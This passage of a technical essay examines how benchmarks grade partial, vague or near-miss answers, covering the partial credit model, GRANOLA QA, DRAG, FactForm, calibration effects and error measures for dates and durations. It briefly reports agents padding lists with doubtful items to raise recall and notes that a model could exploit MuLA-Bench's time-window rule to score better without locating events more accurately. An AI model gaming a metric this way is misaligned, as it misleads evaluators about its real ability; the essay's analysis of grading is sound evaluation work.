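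The partial credit model changes rankings less than this flexibility suggests. Verhelst and Verstralen (2008) point out in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model* that all the model uses from a system's answers to estimate its ability is their total score, with wrong counted as 0, partial as 1 and correct as 2. Systems A and B both have 120 points out of 200, so the model would give them the same ability, just as half credit gives them the same score. The model also estimates how hard each label is to reach on each question, but systems graded on the same questions still rank in the same order as under half credit.

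The order could also change on a benchmark like LoCoMo-Plus, which mixes question types, because a correct answer counts as 2 on a question with three labels and as 1 on a question with two. The three-label questions would then have twice the influence.

Verhelst and Verstralen also reject the common reading of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ as the difficulties of successive steps in a solution. They imagine two arithmetic problems with the same first two steps, but a manageable third step in one and a nearly impossible third step in the other. On the harder problem, students who complete two steps get stuck there, so a score of 2 is more common relative to a score of 1. The estimated difficulty of the second step is therefore lower for that problem, even though the step is the same in both.

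They do find the model useful for scores that count the correct parts of an answer, even if getting one part right makes another more likely, as long as different questions remain independent of one another. It therefore suits five-fact questions, since someone who knows one fact about a subject probably knows others. The model is harder to use in practice because a school exam may have thousands of test takers, while a benchmark paper often compares fewer than ten systems, too few to estimate two separate values for every question with any precision.

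### Recording three labels and counting one

*SleuthBench* offers a simpler compromise by reporting a strict accuracy figure. It also publishes all three counts in an appendix, so readers can check whether the weight chosen for partial credit matters.

For the six models tested with only a Python tool, it doesn't. The order by most correct answers is the same as the order by fewest incorrect ones, so every weight from 0 to 1 gives the same ranking. The makers then gave the models a second tool, the Empirical Layer, which supplies ready-made statistics about each data table. With it, the top of the ranking does depend on the weight:

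| Model | Correct | Partial | Incorrect | Strict | Half credit | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 118 | 6 | 16 | 84.3 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 115 | 10 | 15 | 82.1 | 85.7 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 115 | 9 | 16 | 82.1 | 85.4 | 88.6 |

Terra and Fable tie at a partial-credit weight of $(118 - 115)/(10 - 6) = 0.75$. Terra leads under strict grading and half credit, and Fable leads under lenient grading. None of these gaps matters much, because each model answered only 140 questions and the standard error of each strict score is about 3 percentage points. The questions also come in pairs that ask about the same pattern in different words, so there are fewer than 140 independent tests.

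An unchanged accuracy figure can also hide a rise in incorrect answers. On questions about data quality, the makers describe accuracy as unchanged by the Empirical Layer, at 83.8% without it and 84.0% with it. Across all six models, correct answers went from 382 to 383 out of 456, but partial answers fell from 24 to 12 and incorrect ones rose from 50 to 61. With half credit for partial answers, the score would have dropped from 86.4% to 85.3%. The rise in incorrect answers is small enough to be chance, and some may not be false answers, because the makers also marked empty responses and runs that hit a length limit as incorrect.

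Half credit would barely have changed the paper's main result. The Empirical Layer raised overall accuracy by 12.0 points under strict grading and would have raised it by 11.8 points with half credit.

*IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how well models protect personal information that involves several people. On five of its nine questions, the judge can flag a list as a partial match, but this flag doesn't affect the main accuracy figures. Separate tables report the rate of partial matches by question. Nearly all of them occur on two questions, one about who else the information concerns and one about what others could infer about them, so partial credit would barely change accuracy on the other three.

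The flag for partial answers covers lists that leave out correct items, lists that add wrong ones, and lists that do both. In a privacy test, overlooking someone whose information is exposed could do more harm than naming someone who isn't affected. Readers can't tell from the published rates how often each error occurred, so the count of partial answers would be more useful if the judge also recorded what was wrong with each one.

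## Answers that are true but vague or incomplete

An imperfect answer can be too general, like "seafood" for "grilled salmon", or close but wrong, like "grilled trout". It can also leave out part of a list, or contain the right answer and add something false. A benchmark with only one label for partial credit needs a rule for which of these answers receive it, and some published rubrics give it to both true and false answers.

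### One dinner, three grading schemes

Suppose that in LoCoMo-Plus's salmon example the question is "What did she eat for dinner?", the reference answer is "grilled salmon", and she ate nothing else. The table assumes a judge who marks an answer partial if it gets something right without fully answering the question. The last row uses "grilled salmon and rice" as the reference, because an answer can only be an incomplete list if the correct answer has several items.

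| Answer | What is wrong with it | Three-level | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seafood | True but coarse | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Food | True of any dinner | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Grilled trout | Specific but false | 0 or 0.5 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Salmon and a steak | Right, plus a falsehood | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Grilled salmon (rice missing) | Incomplete list | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the correct answer is "grilled salmon". Strict binary grading gives 0 to every answer that doesn't fully match, so "seafood", which is true and useful, scores the same as "grilled trout", which names the wrong fish. Lenient binary grading gives full marks to "salmon and a steak", even though the steak is wrong. Three-level grading avoids both results, but it gives the same half point to "salmon and a steak", "seafood" and "food", which is true but which anyone could have guessed. "Grilled trout" could be labeled either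 wrong or partly correct, because a judge could give credit for "grilled".

Clearer instructions can settle some of these cases. Feng and colleagues tell their judges that "a shared parent category" doesn't make up for naming the wrong thing. Under that rule, if the correct answer is salmon, "grilled trout" gets no credit for naming another fish.

### How published rubrics sort imperfect answers

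*SleuthBench* gives its partial label to incomplete lists, which can be entirely true. It gives the same label to answers that get the direction of a change right but its size wrong, such as saying sales rose by 10% when they rose by 30%. Its published count of partial answers therefore includes false statements.

The rubric in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) is narrower. It reserves partial for answers that are "accurate and nearly complete but not at the correct level of detail", which excludes the steak. It also seems to treat too much detail as a fault, so "grilled salmon with lemon" could lose points even if there was lemon. The yes-or-no judge in *CORE* (2026), a paper on AI search agents, must accept an answer more precise than the reference as long as the extra details are correct. It would reject "seafood" because that isn't equivalent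 to the reference.

*DR-MMSearchAgent* (2026), another paper on search agents, uses the labels correct, incorrect and not attempted. When the reference is "Malia and Sasha", the answer "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect. An answer that names only Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other daughter is labeled not attempted, as is "I don't know". "Seafood" would presumably get that label too, since it leaves out the important information without contradicting it.

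Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, keep vague answers and abstentions apart in the labels but not in the main score. Their benchmark has 6,000 factual questions. With $c$ correct, $p$ partial, $i$ incorrect and $a$ unanswered, the score is

$$100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

A partial answer scores zero, the same as an abstention, while a false answer loses a point. One example of a partial answer is "25" when the reference is 24.8 and the question asks for one decimal place. The answer is true but imprecise if read as a rounded figure and false if read as an exact one, and a grader can't tell from the answer which reading is correct.

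*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures omissions and additions separately when the answer is a list. Precision is the share of submitted items that are right, and recall is the share of right items that the system submitted. If the reference is salmon and the answer is salmon and steak, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1. If the reference is salmon and rice and the answer is salmon, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. The benchmark's main ranking score, F1, combines precision and recall. It is 2/3 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the system added a wrong item or left out a right one.

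Gupta and colleagues therefore also sort answers into four categories, one of which is for complete lists with false extras. This separate category matters because some of the agents they tested submitted many doubtful items to raise their recall. The "partially correct" category is still mixed, because it includes any list with some but not all of the right items, even if the rest are false. If the reference were salmon and rice, "salmon and a steak" would belong there.

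### GRANOLA QA: reference answers from fine to coarse

Benchmark designers can list acceptable vague answers in advance, so that the judge doesn't have to decide whether each one is good enough. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed a way to do this called GRANOLA QA, short for "granularity of labels". Each question has a series of reference answers, $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_\ell$, ordered from most to least specific. Each level can include several equivalent wordings.

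A program finds the most specific level $i$ at which the response matches a reference answer. A match means that their token F1, the word-overlap measure, exceeds a chosen threshold. The response then gets two scores:

- Accuracy is 1 if there is a match at any level, and 0 otherwise.
- Informativeness is $\exp(-\lambda(i-1))$ for a match at level $i$, and 0 if there is no match.

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how quickly credit falls as answers become vaguer. Near zero, any true answer on the list earns almost full marks. At high values, only the most specific answer earns much. With $\lambda = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, each step down the list halves the credit:

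| Response | Level | Accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grilled salmon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fish | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Seafood | 4 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Food | Not listed | 0 | 0 |

The two scores are separate, so a reader can see both how often a system was right and how informative its answers were. But the informativeness score depends on how many levels someone wrote down for the answer. If the list were only "grilled salmon" and "seafood", "seafood" would be at level 2 and earn 0.5 instead of 0.125.

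In practice, the level assigned to the same answer varies. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) rescaled the lists in Yona and colleagues' dataset so each ran from 1 (finest) to 4 (coarsest). "England" appeared 487 times, with an average level of 3.25 and a variance of 0.44. Some of that variation is reasonable, since "England" is a more precise answer to some questions than to others.

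Matching by word overlap can also accept wrong answers. Yona and colleagues list "London" as a match for "London Borough of Sutton", with an F1 of 0.40. "Grilled trout" has an F1 of 0.50 with "grilled salmon", so a threshold low enough to accept "London" would also accept "grilled trout" as a match at the finest level and give it full marks.

Yona and colleagues built the GRANOLA-EQ dataset from existing questions based on facts in Wikidata, a public database. They looked up Wikidata's short descriptions of the people, places or things in each question and answer, then gave these to PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, and told it to write increasingly coarse answers. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. The researchers removed 9.5% of the questions because a description seemed to be about the wrong thing, such as a film instead of a book.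 The final dataset has 12,452 questions of 16 types, with an average of 2.9 answers each.

They checked 124 of the questions and their 358 answers by hand. All the generated answers were true. In 9% of the examples, the answers were in the wrong order, as when "a public university" came before "a public university in Utah". In 6%, an answer was too obvious to show any knowledge, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer.

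### DRAG: giving a vaguer answer when unsure

A model can earn credit for a vague answer only if it gives one, and models tend to be specific even when they are guessing. Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born and got three wrong dates, March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in the correct year, 1958. He was born on December 1.

Their method for recovering the year is Decoding with Response Aggregation, or DRAG. It has two steps:

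1. Sample several responses to the same question, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Have a language model write the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or "IDK" if they have nothing meaningful in common.

For Bils, this should give "1958". In tests on two sizes of PaLM 2, adding coarse answers to the references raised DRAG's measured accuracy by nearly 20 points. This gain comes from grading DRAG's answers differently, so it doesn't measure DRAG's advantage over ordinary answering. When the model gave its most likely answer instead, coarse references raised accuracy by about 5 points, because it rarely gave coarse answers.

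For the smaller model, PaLM 2-M, whether DRAG looks better than ordinary answering depends on the grading scheme. DRAG cut false answers from 50% to about 36%, raised true but coarse ones from about 5% to 20%, and abstained on 7% of questions. By subtraction, fully specific correct answers fell from about 45% to 37%. DRAG would therefore score about 8 points worse than ordinary answering under strict grading, but about 7 points better if any true answer on the list counted.

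Models newer than PaLM 2, which dates from 2023, still give too much detail. Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues tested models including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-32B on 16,689 questions, using an automatic measure of how coarse a text is. Wrong answers were slightly more specific than correct ones, averaging 66.0 against 69.6, where higher means coarser. This gap may have another cause, since the questions that the models got wrong also had more specific reference answers and so may have been harder.

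In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked four open-weight models for the birth and death dates of well-known people, and counted a less precise answer as correct if it was true. They also tried reducing every date to its year, or to its century for the smallest model.

| Model | Ordinary answers | DRAG | Dates cut down |
|---|---|---|---|
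| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8% | 9.4% | 87.1% (century) |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 23.3% | 74.5% (year) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 71.4% | 84.0% (year) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 62.9% | 83.3% (year) |

DRAG helped the two larger models and hurt the two smaller ones. The smallest sometimes repeated parts of the prompt instead of combining its answers. Deleting the day and month from Ministral's dates nearly doubled its accuracy, which means many of its wrong dates had the right year. All four models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, which may be better at judging how much detail they can give.

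The 87% for the smallest model also shows why accuracy is a poor measure on its own, since the century of someone's birth tells a reader very little. Ellinger and Groh therefore measure how far an answer narrows down the possibilities. If $\Omega_0$ is the range of possibilities at the start, $\Omega(\ell)$ the range left by a true answer at level $\ell$, and $\Omega^*$ the range left by the most precise answer, the credit is

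$$G(\ell) = \frac{\log(\Omega_0 / \Omega(\ell))}{\log(\Omega_0 / \Omega^*)}$$

The scale for dates runs from 1,000 years to a single day. A correct year scores $\log 1{,}000 / \log 365{,}000 = 0.54$, a month 0.73 and a century 0.18. For places, a country scores 0.51 and a continent 0.18. Half a point is about right for a year or a country on this scale, but much too generous for a century or a continent. A false answer loses a full point, and no answer scores 0. When the smallest model answers with a century, it is right 87% of the time but scores only 3.4 out of 100.

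Ellinger and Groh then trained each model to adjust the level of detail in its answers. They sampled 20 answers per question and trained the model to give the most specific value that at least 16 of them supported, or to answer "I don't know" if there was none. On dates, the trained Ministral scored 29.6, compared with 15.0 for cutting every date to the year. Gemma scored 29.9 with the simple cut and 15.5 after training. Samples can also agree on a wrong answer. All 20 of Gemma's answers put the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898, but he was born in 1893.

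The benefit of training also depended on the penalty for false answers. When Ellinger and Groh scored false answers 0 instead of −1, all four trained models did worse than the untrained ones on places. Their answers about places were false less often but also contained less correct information.

### A floor for trivial answers

A benchmark needs a minimum level of detail, because otherwise "Earth" would earn credit as a true answer to where Fiona Lewis was born. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could give it with the name in the question blanked out. For example, someone could answer "Where was [X] born?" with "Earth" and "What did [X] eat for dinner?" with "food". They told PaLM 2-L to stop before reaching trivial answers and used a fixed list to delete others, such as "person" and "university". The 6% that were trivial in their manual check had passed both steps.

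Ellinger and Groh tested what happens when correct answers don't have to meet a minimum level of detail. They wrote one empty answer for each of four kinds of question: "was written by an author", "was married to someone", "is owned by an entity", and "is represented by a record label". They counted these answers as correct and compared them with the models' answers to about 2,650 questions. In each comparison, a correct answer beat a false one, and the more specific of two correct answers won.

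The empty answers won more often than they lost against all four models, both before and after training. The trained Qwen came closest, winning 33% of comparisons and losing 48%. Half credit would also favor empty answers. If a judge marked every empty answer partial, a system with no knowledge would score 50%, while Gemma, the best of the untrained models, gave a correct answer at any level of detail only 25% of the time.

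Ellinger and Groh's formula sets the floor for places at zero, because "Earth" rules out no cities and so earns $\log 1 = 0$. But neither the formula nor the blanked-name test catches a lucky guess. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could answer "Russia" because a name sounds Russian, and that coarse answers are easier to guess in general. Guessing could therefore explain part of one of their main results, that accuracy on obscure people and things held up much better when coarse answers counted. They read this result as a sign that the models knew something general about those people and things. A simple check for a benchmark about conversations is to ask the model the same questions without showing it the conversation and see how many points it still gets.

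### When the reference answer is too narrow

A judge that has only a reference answer may be unable to tell whether a different answer is less specific, incomplete or false. Feng and colleagues cite a question about where in Australia the character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The reference answer is Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne. One system answered "Melbourne", and a binary judge gave it 0, although people who looked up the facts marked it correct. Another question asked for both ends of a river, but the reference gave only one, so the complete answer looked wrong.

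Feng and colleagues studied 998 answers from EVOUNA, an existing dataset with reference-based labels, and had people fact-check 400 of them. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct were factually wrong. Vague answers account for only some of the 30%. Others were marked incorrect because the reference answer was outdated, such as one that still gave Cleveland as Ohio's largest city.

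Their own grader, FactForm, looks up facts before it grades. A language model searches Wikipedia using only the question, so the answer can't influence the search, and writes a short note on what it finds. A judge then fills in a form, which includes whether the answer is equivalent to the reference, more specific, coarser, incomplete or different. A program converts the form into a score:

- An answer that matches the reference, or is more specific and consistent with it, gets 1.
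- For any other answer, the note decides if it can, with 1 for support and 0 for contradiction.
- If the note doesn't settle the matter, a coarser answer gets 0.85 and an incomplete one 0.6.
- A false statement about the thing asked multiplies the score by 0.25.

The judge's overall estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct then makes up a tenth of the final score. Before that adjustment, and with no helpful note, "seafood" would get 0.85 and "salmon and a steak" 0.25, so the form distinguishes two answers that each get half a point under three-level grading. However, it sets no minimum for how specific an answer must be, so "food" could also get 0.85.

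FactForm's average error, counting wrongly given and wrongly withheld credit equally, was 0.077. The best of eight other graders, a binary judge given only the reference answers, had an average error of 0.112. FactForm's whole advantage came from answers that EVOUNA had labeled incorrect, and the binary judge was more accurate on answers labeled correct. The experiment can't show whether 0.85 and 0.6 are good values for partial credit, because only about 1% of answers received them and changing them had almost no effect. In tests of four earlier graders, labels such as "coarser" and "partial" were among the most likely to change when the grader ran again.

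### How grading errors affect confidence

Developers also use graded answers to decide when to trust a model. A model can output a probability that its answer is right, and a system can show only the answers whose probability is above a threshold. These probabilities are often too high, so developers compare them with adjusted versions and keep the version with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the grade.

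Suppose a model is 100% confident in a correct answer, and an adjustment lowers that confidence to 72%. If the grader correctly gives the answer 1, the squared gaps between confidence and grade are 0 for the original and 0.08 for the adjusted version, so the original looks better. If the grader wrongly gives 0, the squared gaps are 1 and 0.52, and the adjusted version looks better by 0.48. If the grader gives half a point, they are 0.25 and 0.05, and the adjusted version still looks better, but only by 0.20. Partial credit therefore reduces the distortion caused by rejecting a true answer but doesn't eliminate it.

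Feng and colleagues derive the general rule. For two versions of the confidence, $p_a$ and $p_b$, grading errors change the difference between their Brier scores by

$$-2\sum_i w_i\,(p_{ai} - p_{bi})(s_i - Y_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the grade, $Y_i$ the true label and $w_i$ the weight of answer $i$. Each wrongly rejected answer favors whichever version was less confident in it, so a grader that is consistently too strict pushes the choice toward low confidence.

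On 141 answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B, the best adjustments improved the Brier score by 0.239 under exact-match grades but worsened it by 0.103 under human grades. With a threshold of 80%, the adjusted system would have shown 57 fewer correct answers for every 100 questions answered, while blocking only 8 more wrong ones. In a second test with new questions, the Brier score worsened by only 0.017 under human grades, which could be chance. Paraphrases and faulty references caused many of the grading errors, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting vague answers.

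### Is vague recall worth half a point?

The main argument for partial credit is that remembering something vaguely differs from not remembering it at all. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) offers some support for this. The researchers split long texts by language models into single claims and had the model rate its confidence in each. When its confidence in a claim was low, the model wrote vaguer versions, and the researchers kept the most specific version it was sufficiently confident in. Across five models and two benchmarks, this balanced errors and lost information better than deleting the doubtful claims, by up to 36% on their combined measure.

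They measure information by how many possibilities a claim rules out, which doesn't show whether the reader needed that information. The answer "seafood" is little help to someone who wants to cook the same dinner again, but it's enough to make someone ask for details before sharing the leftovers with a guest who has a shellfish allergy. The value of a vague answer depends on the purpose of the question, and most benchmark questions don't state one. They can, however, state the required level of detail, as AA-Omniscience does by asking for a figure to one decimal place. Marking a vague answer wrong is then fair, because it doesn't follow the instructions.

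The argument from memory also has a weakness, because a system that answers "grilled trout" may remember just as much as one that answers "seafood" and have guessed the rest. Before training, one of Ellinger and Groh's models named Jean Racine as the author of the *Henriade*, a poem by Voltaire. Afterwards it answered "a French author". Racine was a French author, so both answers may reflect the same partial knowledge, but three-level grading would give half a point to "a French author" and nothing to "Jean Racine". The better reason for grading them differently is that "a French author" doesn't mislead anyone.

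A benchmark can measure vague memory by asking about it directly. Yona and colleagues suggest changing the question, for example from "When was Mark Bils born?" to "In what year was Mark Bils born?" A memory test could likewise ask both "What dish did she eat?" and "What kind of food did she eat?" Binary grading works for each question, and a system that guesses "grilled trout" on the first question can still get credit for answering "seafood" on the second.

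## Dates, durations and orderings

LoCoMo-Plus allows no partial credit on questions about time, arguing that such questions have exact answers, so a near miss is wrong. That argument works for a false date, but not for a true date that is too vague. It is also harder to apply to durations, because people count days and years in more than one way.

### Coarse dates and near misses

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "When did Priya join the choir?" with the reference answer "7 May 2023". The answer "8 May 2023" is close but wrong. The answer "May 2023" is true, though less precise than the reference. Graders can still give it no credit, but they need a different reason, such as that the question asked for a particular day.

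A middle label can reward either kind of answer, with opposite results. The table assumes that "close" means within a week.

| Answer | What is wrong with it | Exact match | Half credit if true but coarse | Half credit if close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2023 | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| May 2023 | The day is missing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 May 2023 | One day late | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 June 2023 | One month late | 0 | 0 | 0 |

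Multi-level reference answers like those in GRANOLA QA can handle the coarse date, because the people who write them can list "May 2023" and "2023" in advance. They don't help with 8 May, which is false at the finest level.

Measuring the distance between dates doesn't settle which answer is better either. When Python's standard library parses "May 2023" as a date, it fills in the first of the month. The true answer then appears to be six days off, and the false one only one day off.

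Which answer is more useful depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know whether Priya had joined by the concert on 20 May would reach the right conclusion from "8 May" but couldn't tell from "May 2023". Someone filling in a membership record would enter an error if given "8 May", but would see from "May 2023" that they still need to look up the day.

### When the size of an error matters

Exact match also treats all wrong answers alike, whether they are off by a day or a decade. *Time to Revisit Exact Match* (Abbood, Meng and Collier, 2025) illustrates the problem with two questions. The first is how many hours before an anaesthetic a patient should stop taking the drug levodopa, and the expected answer is 8. The second is the time difference between two people in different US time zones, and the expected answer is 3 hours.

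Model A answers 8 and 5, and Model B answers 24 and 3. The correct answers are 8 and 3, so each model gets one question right and they tie at 50%. But Model A's error is 2 hours and Model B's is 16. (The paper mistakenly gives Model B's error as 8.) Someone choosing between the models would want to know about this difference, especially since the larger error concerns a medicine.

The example combines the size of an error with its consequences, but a larger error doesn't always have worse consequences. An answer of 24 hours would leave the patient without the drug for 16 hours longer than necessary. An answer of 2 hours is closer to 8, but the patient would take the drug much nearer to the operation. The distance from 8 isn't enough to determine which answer is more dangerous.

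For some questions, any error makes the answer useless. A traveler who thinks a 7 May flight leaves on 8 May will miss it, and a date of birth that is one day off will fail an identity check. Exact match suits these questions. With a legal deadline, the direction of the error matters most. Someone who thinks the deadline is a day earlier than it is loses a day of preparation, but someone who thinks it is a day later may lose the case. Neither exact match nor a symmetric measure of distance suits this question, because both treat the two errors alike.

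### Two measures of error size

Abbood and colleagues assembled TempAnswerQA, a set of 3,434 questions whose answers are all dates or durations, to test alternatives to exact match. They took 1,697 questions from Test of Time, a benchmark of artificial problems about dates and events, and 1,737 from TempTabQA, which asks about tables from Wikipedia. Six open-weight models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families answered every question twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without.

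The first measure is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE. If the right answer to a question is $a$ and the model gives $g$, the error on that question is

$$100\% \times \frac{|g - a|}{|g| + |a|}$$

and sMAPE is the average of these errors across the questions. Lower is better. Each question contributes between 0% and 100%, and an answer that the software can't convert into a number contributes 100%. The table shows what different answers contribute when the right one is 18 days.

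| Answer | Exact match | Correct if within one day | sMAPE term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 17 days | 0 | 1 | 2.9% |
| 19 days | 0 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 25 days | 0 | 0 | 16.3% |
| 180 days | 0 | 0 | 81.8% |
| Less than a month | 0 | 0 | 100% |

sMAPE separates 19 from 180, as intended, but it gives "less than a month" the worst possible score because that answer, though true, isn't a number. So it helps with near misses but treats coarse answers worse. It also penalizes low answers more than high ones. An answer of 9 days contributes 33.3% and an answer of 27 days contributes 20%, although both are nine days off.

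Percentage errors don't work for calendar dates because they depend on how far the date is from year zero. An answer of 2018 when the right year is 2009 would count as an error of only 0.2%. Abbood and colleagues therefore leave dates out of sMAPE, so it covers 2,742 of the 3,434 questions.

Their second measure, the mean absolute scaled error or MASE, does cover dates. It compares each error with how much the right answers vary, on the theory that someone with general knowledge can rule out implausible answers. One model answered that a professional handball player joined her first senior club at the age of 6, when the right answer was 16. A person would notice that 6 can't be right. The published formula averages a scaled error across the questions. For each question, the scaled error is

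$$\frac{|g - a|}{|a - m|}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the right answers to questions with the same unit, such as years or days. The paper's text describes something different, dividing every error by the average spread of the answers. The distinction matters because in the printed formula, a question whose right answer happens to be close to the average has a denominator near zero. Even a small error on it then produces an enormous score.

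One example suggests that the researchers used the formula as printed. Qwen2.5-7B answered that the racing driver Jenson Button won his first championship in 2018 instead of 2009, and the paper gives the scaled error as 5.12. Dividing 9 by 5.12 gives a denominator of 1.76 years. That is too small to be the typical spread of years in a collection of Wikipedia tables, but it could easily be the distance between 2009 and the average year. If so, a nine-year error about an event in 1990 would have scored about 0.5.

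### How the rankings changed

The next table shows the average of each model's published results over its eight runs (four groups of questions, each with and without examples in the prompt). The last column leaves out one group, the 634 "tail" questions about less popular Wikipedia tables.

| Model | Exact match | sMAPE | MASE | MASE without tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.8% | 11.5% | 1.26 | 0.20 |
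| Phi-4 | 69.7% | 12.4% | 2.96 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.5% | 8.4% | 2.89 | 1.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 13.7% | 4.31 | 1.56 |
| Phi-4-mini | 57.4% | 16.3% | 6.34 | 2.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0% | 23.6% | 2.55 | 2.92 |

Under sMAPE, Qwen2.5-14B moves from third place to first. Abbood and colleagues link this to its training in mathematics and structured data, and recommend it over Llama-3.3-70B where large errors are costly. But much of its lead comes from the format of the answers. On the Wikipedia questions without worked examples, the software couldn't read 320 of the Llama model's 1,737 answers, compared with 37 of Qwen's. Each unreadable answer to a duration question counts as a 100% error. With worked examples, which made most answers readable, Phi-4 leads with an average sMAPE of 6.3%, followed by Qwen2.5-14B at 6.8% and Llama-3.3-70B at 7.3%.

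MASE moves Llama-3.1-8B from last place to second. The paper attributes this to the two Llama models being the only ones not trained on synthetic data, which may distort which dates and durations a model treats as plausible. But without the tail questions, MASE ranks all six models in the same order as exact match. The tail scores are also very unstable. On the tail questions, a baseline that always gave the average answer scored 123.88, and one that always gave the median scored 2.29. A few questions with tiny denominators could produce such scores.

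MASE also skips unreadable answers instead of penalizing them. Llama-3.1-8B gave 512 such answers on the Wikipedia questions without examples, the most of any model. Together, these problems make the synthetic-data explanation hard to accept on this evidence.

Abbood and colleagues also observe that some models had a low sMAPE despite rarely giving the exact answer, and conclude that exact match underestimates how well the models understand the questions. On the arithmetic questions from Test of Time, Llama-3.1-8B with worked examples was exactly right 20.6% of the time and had an sMAPE of 23.7%. But always giving the median answer produced an sMAPE of 23.1% with no exact answers. A benchmark that gives credit for close answers should publish such a baseline, because a system can often get close by giving a typical answer.

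### Why so many answers are off by one

The evidence is firmer that the most common error was being off by exactly one. This error accounted for 49.5% of the wrong answers that the software could read on the Wikipedia questions, and 11.6% on Test of Time. No other error was nearly as common in either case.

Abbood and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity at the boundaries of time periods. Mark Bils, from an earlier example, was born on December 1, 1958. Subtracting years gives an age of 62 in 2020, but he was 61 until December. If a table gives only his year of birth, both ages are defensible. If birthdays and events are spread evenly over the year, subtracting years gives an age one year too high about half the time.

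Day counts are similarly ambiguous, since Monday to Friday is four days if you subtract and five if you count both ends. Test of Time includes trick questions based on this ambiguity, which made up 6.9% of the questions but 22.4% of the off-by-one errors. Time-zone questions, which don't involve this choice, made up 5.9% of the questions and 0.4% of those errors.

The pattern supports the explanation but doesn't show how many of the errors were ambiguous. One Test of Time question gives the full birth dates of two people, February 18 and December 30, 2004, and asks how many days old the first was when the second was 991 days old. The answer is 1,307, because they were born 316 days apart. A model that answers 1,308 has made an arithmetic mistake. Small errors may also be common because many right answers are small numbers.

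Forgiving every off-by-one error would raise the six models' average accuracy from 73.6% to about 82.5% on the Wikipedia questions and from 50.5% to about 55.4% on Test of Time. The published counts of these errors combine all six models, so they don't show whether the ranking would change.

### Tolerance with two labels

A benchmark can forgive small errors without a partial label, as SleuthBench does when it accepts numbers within 5% of the reference. It sets a tolerance $\delta$ and marks an answer correct if

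$$|g - a| \le \delta$$

and wrong otherwise. Exact match is the case where $\delta = 0$, and a larger tolerance only moves the line between the two labels. With a tolerance of one day, 19 days counts as fully correct when the answer is 18, and 20 days counts as fully wrong. A three-level scheme could instead give 19 days half a point, which would record that it was close but not right.

Raising the tolerance can never lower a score, so accuracy on a benchmark means little unless readers know its tolerance. The table summarizes the rules of four benchmarks, none of which has a partial label for these questions.

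| Benchmark | Near misses | Coarse answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo-Plus | Wrong | Wrong |
| LongMemEval | Correct if a count is off by one | Wrong |
| MuLA-Bench | Correct if within 3 seconds | Correct if a window of up to 10 seconds fits |
| DateAugBench | Wrong | Wrong |

In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) test the memory of chat assistants with 500 questions. On questions about time, they tell the judge not to penalize off-by-one errors in a number of days, weeks or months, such as an answer of 19 days when the reference is 18.

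The size of this off-by-one allowance depends on the unit. If the right answer is two weeks, "three weeks" is off by one and passes, but "21 days", the same length of time, is off by seven and fails. An answer of 6 months passes when the right answer is 5 months, an error of about 30 days, while an answer of 20 days fails when the right answer is 18 days.

The judge must also reject an answer that "only contains a subset of the information" required. LongMemEval therefore gives full marks to a count that is off by one and no marks to a correct but incomplete date. Accepting off-by-one counts is reasonable if they mostly reflect different ways of counting, but it is harder to defend when a question gives exact dates and says which days to count.

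*MuLA-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,038 questions about long audio recordings, some of them about when something happens. For those, a language model checks whether the answer refers to the right event, and a program then passes the answer if its time is within 3 seconds of the reference.

The benchmark also limits any time window a model gives as an answer to 10 seconds. Otherwise, a model could answer "between the beginning and the end" and always be right. Banning trivial answers such as "Earth" for someone's birthplace serves the same purpose.

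A short window still allows a larger error than a single time does. Suppose the event happens at 16:06 and the model's best guess is 16:13. The answer "16:13" fails because it is 7 seconds late, but "16:08 to 16:18" passes because the 3-second tolerance extends the start of the window to 16:05. With a 10-second window centered on the guess, the guess can be up to 8 seconds off. A model that learned this rule could improve its score without locating events any more accurately.

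In one Turkish recording, a count of stitches rises from 63 to 69 at 16:06. Several models identified this event but gave the time as 15:57, 16:26 or 14:32. These answers all score zero, as would an answer about a different event. Yang and colleagues define the score as the product of two checks, one for the event and one for the time, so publishing the result of each check would show which checks failed without giving partial credit.

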